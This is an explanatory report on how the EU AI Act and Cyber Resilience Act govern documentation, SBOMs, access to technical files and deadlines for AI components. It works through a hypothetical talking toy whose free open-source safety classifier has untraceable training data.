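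According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the law covers software that customers download but not software they only use over the internet. A filter sold as a download is therefore covered, but a moderation service that customers call remotely generally is not. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own rules, so the maker of the insulin pump does not have to produce an SBOM under this law.

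Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Open-Source Software* explains that open-source software gets special treatment but is not fully exempt. Duties depend mainly on whether someone supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. A student who posts a free classifier and earns nothing from it has no duties as a manufacturer, but a company that sells an edition of it may have them. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use, which the law calls stewards, have lighter duties that do not include an SBOM.

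The Act does not specify whether an SBOM must list model weights or training data. It defines software as computer code, and the SBOM covers components that the product contains. Training data normally stays with the developer, so the SBOM probably does not have to list it. The status of weights is less clear, because they ship with the product but are numbers rather than code in the usual sense. A manufacturer could list the library that runs a classifier, leave out the classifier's weights, and argue that it had complied.

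Garberding (2026), a slide deck on SBOMs for AI, adds weights, training data, fine-tuning and prompts to the usual dependency list. The longer list is more useful to an auditor, but manufacturers cannot assume that the law requires it. Those that want to document more than the legal minimum can use the voluntary G7 list.

### Who may read the documents

| Document | Written by | Available to |
|---|---|---|
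| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Provider of the high-risk system | Authorities and notified bodies |
| Instructions for use, including accuracy | Provider of the high-risk system | Companies that use the system; for most Annex III systems, everyone |
| Information under Article 25 | Supplier of the component | Provider of the high-risk system |
| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | Model provider | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
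| Information for companies that build on the model | Model provider | Those companies |
| Summary of training data | Model provider | Everyone |
| SBOM | Manufacturer | Market surveillance authorities, on a reasoned request |

The training data summary must be public. Providers of most Annex III systems must also enter the instructions for use in a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and migration. A manufacturer may choose to share its SBOM with customers, but even an authority must give reasons and show that it needs the document to check compliance, according to the annex quoted in Microchip's *Securing the Intangibles*. An independent researcher who suspects that a filter is faulty has no right to see most of these documents.

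Trade secrets and the risk of evasion justify some of this secrecy. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the name of the base model or the date of a test, but the law does not require providers to publish those details separately.

### The timetable

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models; older ones have until August 2, 2027 |
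| August 2, 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| September 11, 2026 | Reporting of vulnerabilities and incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| December 11, 2027 | Rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including SBOMs |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission seems likely to use these powers sparingly at first. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mainly held technical talks with companies and expects to use formal powers when talks are not enough.

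The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. That standard is separate from ISO 42001, the standard used for IBM's certificate. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An insulin pump that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without an Annex IV file for its monitor.

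In the US, by contrast, the White House budget office dropped its requirement for supplier attestations in January 2026. Even the old rule was narrower than the EU's, because it applied only to software the government used, and suppliers attested only that they followed secure development practices in general. They did not have to disclose what a classifier was trained on or how many harmful prompts it missed.

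### A free classifier in a talking toy

Suppose a company launches a talking teddy bear in 2031, when all these rules and the EU's new toy regulation should apply. A chatbot writes the bear's replies, and a small classifier inside the toy checks each one before the child hears it. The company downloaded the classifier free from Hugging Face, where a student had posted it under an open-source license. The student made it by fine-tuning an open general-purpose model on 50,000 labeled sentences, but the model card doesn't describe the sentences or the people who labeled them.

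The classifier has a safety function because, according to the toy's manual, it stops the bear from giving dangerous advice, such as how to light a match. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, AI safety components in toys are high-risk even if the manufacturer can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The company counts as the provider because it sells the bear under its own name, as the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25* explains, so it has to write the Annex IV documentation.

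The company can complete some of that documentation itself by identifying the classifier, recording its version and testing it on thousands of questions that children might ask. It depends on the student to explain where the 50,000 sentences came from and how they were labeled. The student has no duty to answer, because the exception in Article 25 covers free components and the fine-tuning was much too small to make the student a provider of a general-purpose model.

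The maker of the base model has to publish a summary of its training data, but that summary doesn't cover the sentences used to train the classifier to recognize danger. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the student is not a manufacturer and doesn't have to draw up an SBOM. The toy company is a manufacturer, so it must draw one up and also take care when choosing outside components. Sorena's *Component due diligence* lists possible checks, such as reading the component's SBOM "when available", looking for known vulnerabilities and running additional security tests. None of these checks would show who labeled the classifier's training sentences.

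The documentation therefore has a gap at the fine-tuning step. The law makes the toy company responsible for the classifier's training data but gives it no right to obtain information about that data from the student. The company could ask the student anyway, or instead pay a commercial supplier that has to sign an Article 25 agreement. It could also train its own classifier on data it has documented, which would be affordable if the training were as short as WildGuard's.

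It would be cheaper to replace the classifier with a fixed list of banned words. Such a list is ordinary software with no training data to document, but it would miss most of the dangerous advice that uses harmless words. A strict regulator could therefore end up with a toy that is better documented but protects children less well. The regulator could reduce this risk by giving weight to thorough tests of the finished toy when nobody can trace the origin of a free component.

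Even if the company tests the classifier thoroughly, the results go into a file for the authorities and any notified body. Unless the company publishes what it learned, the next toy maker to download the classifier will find the same empty model card.
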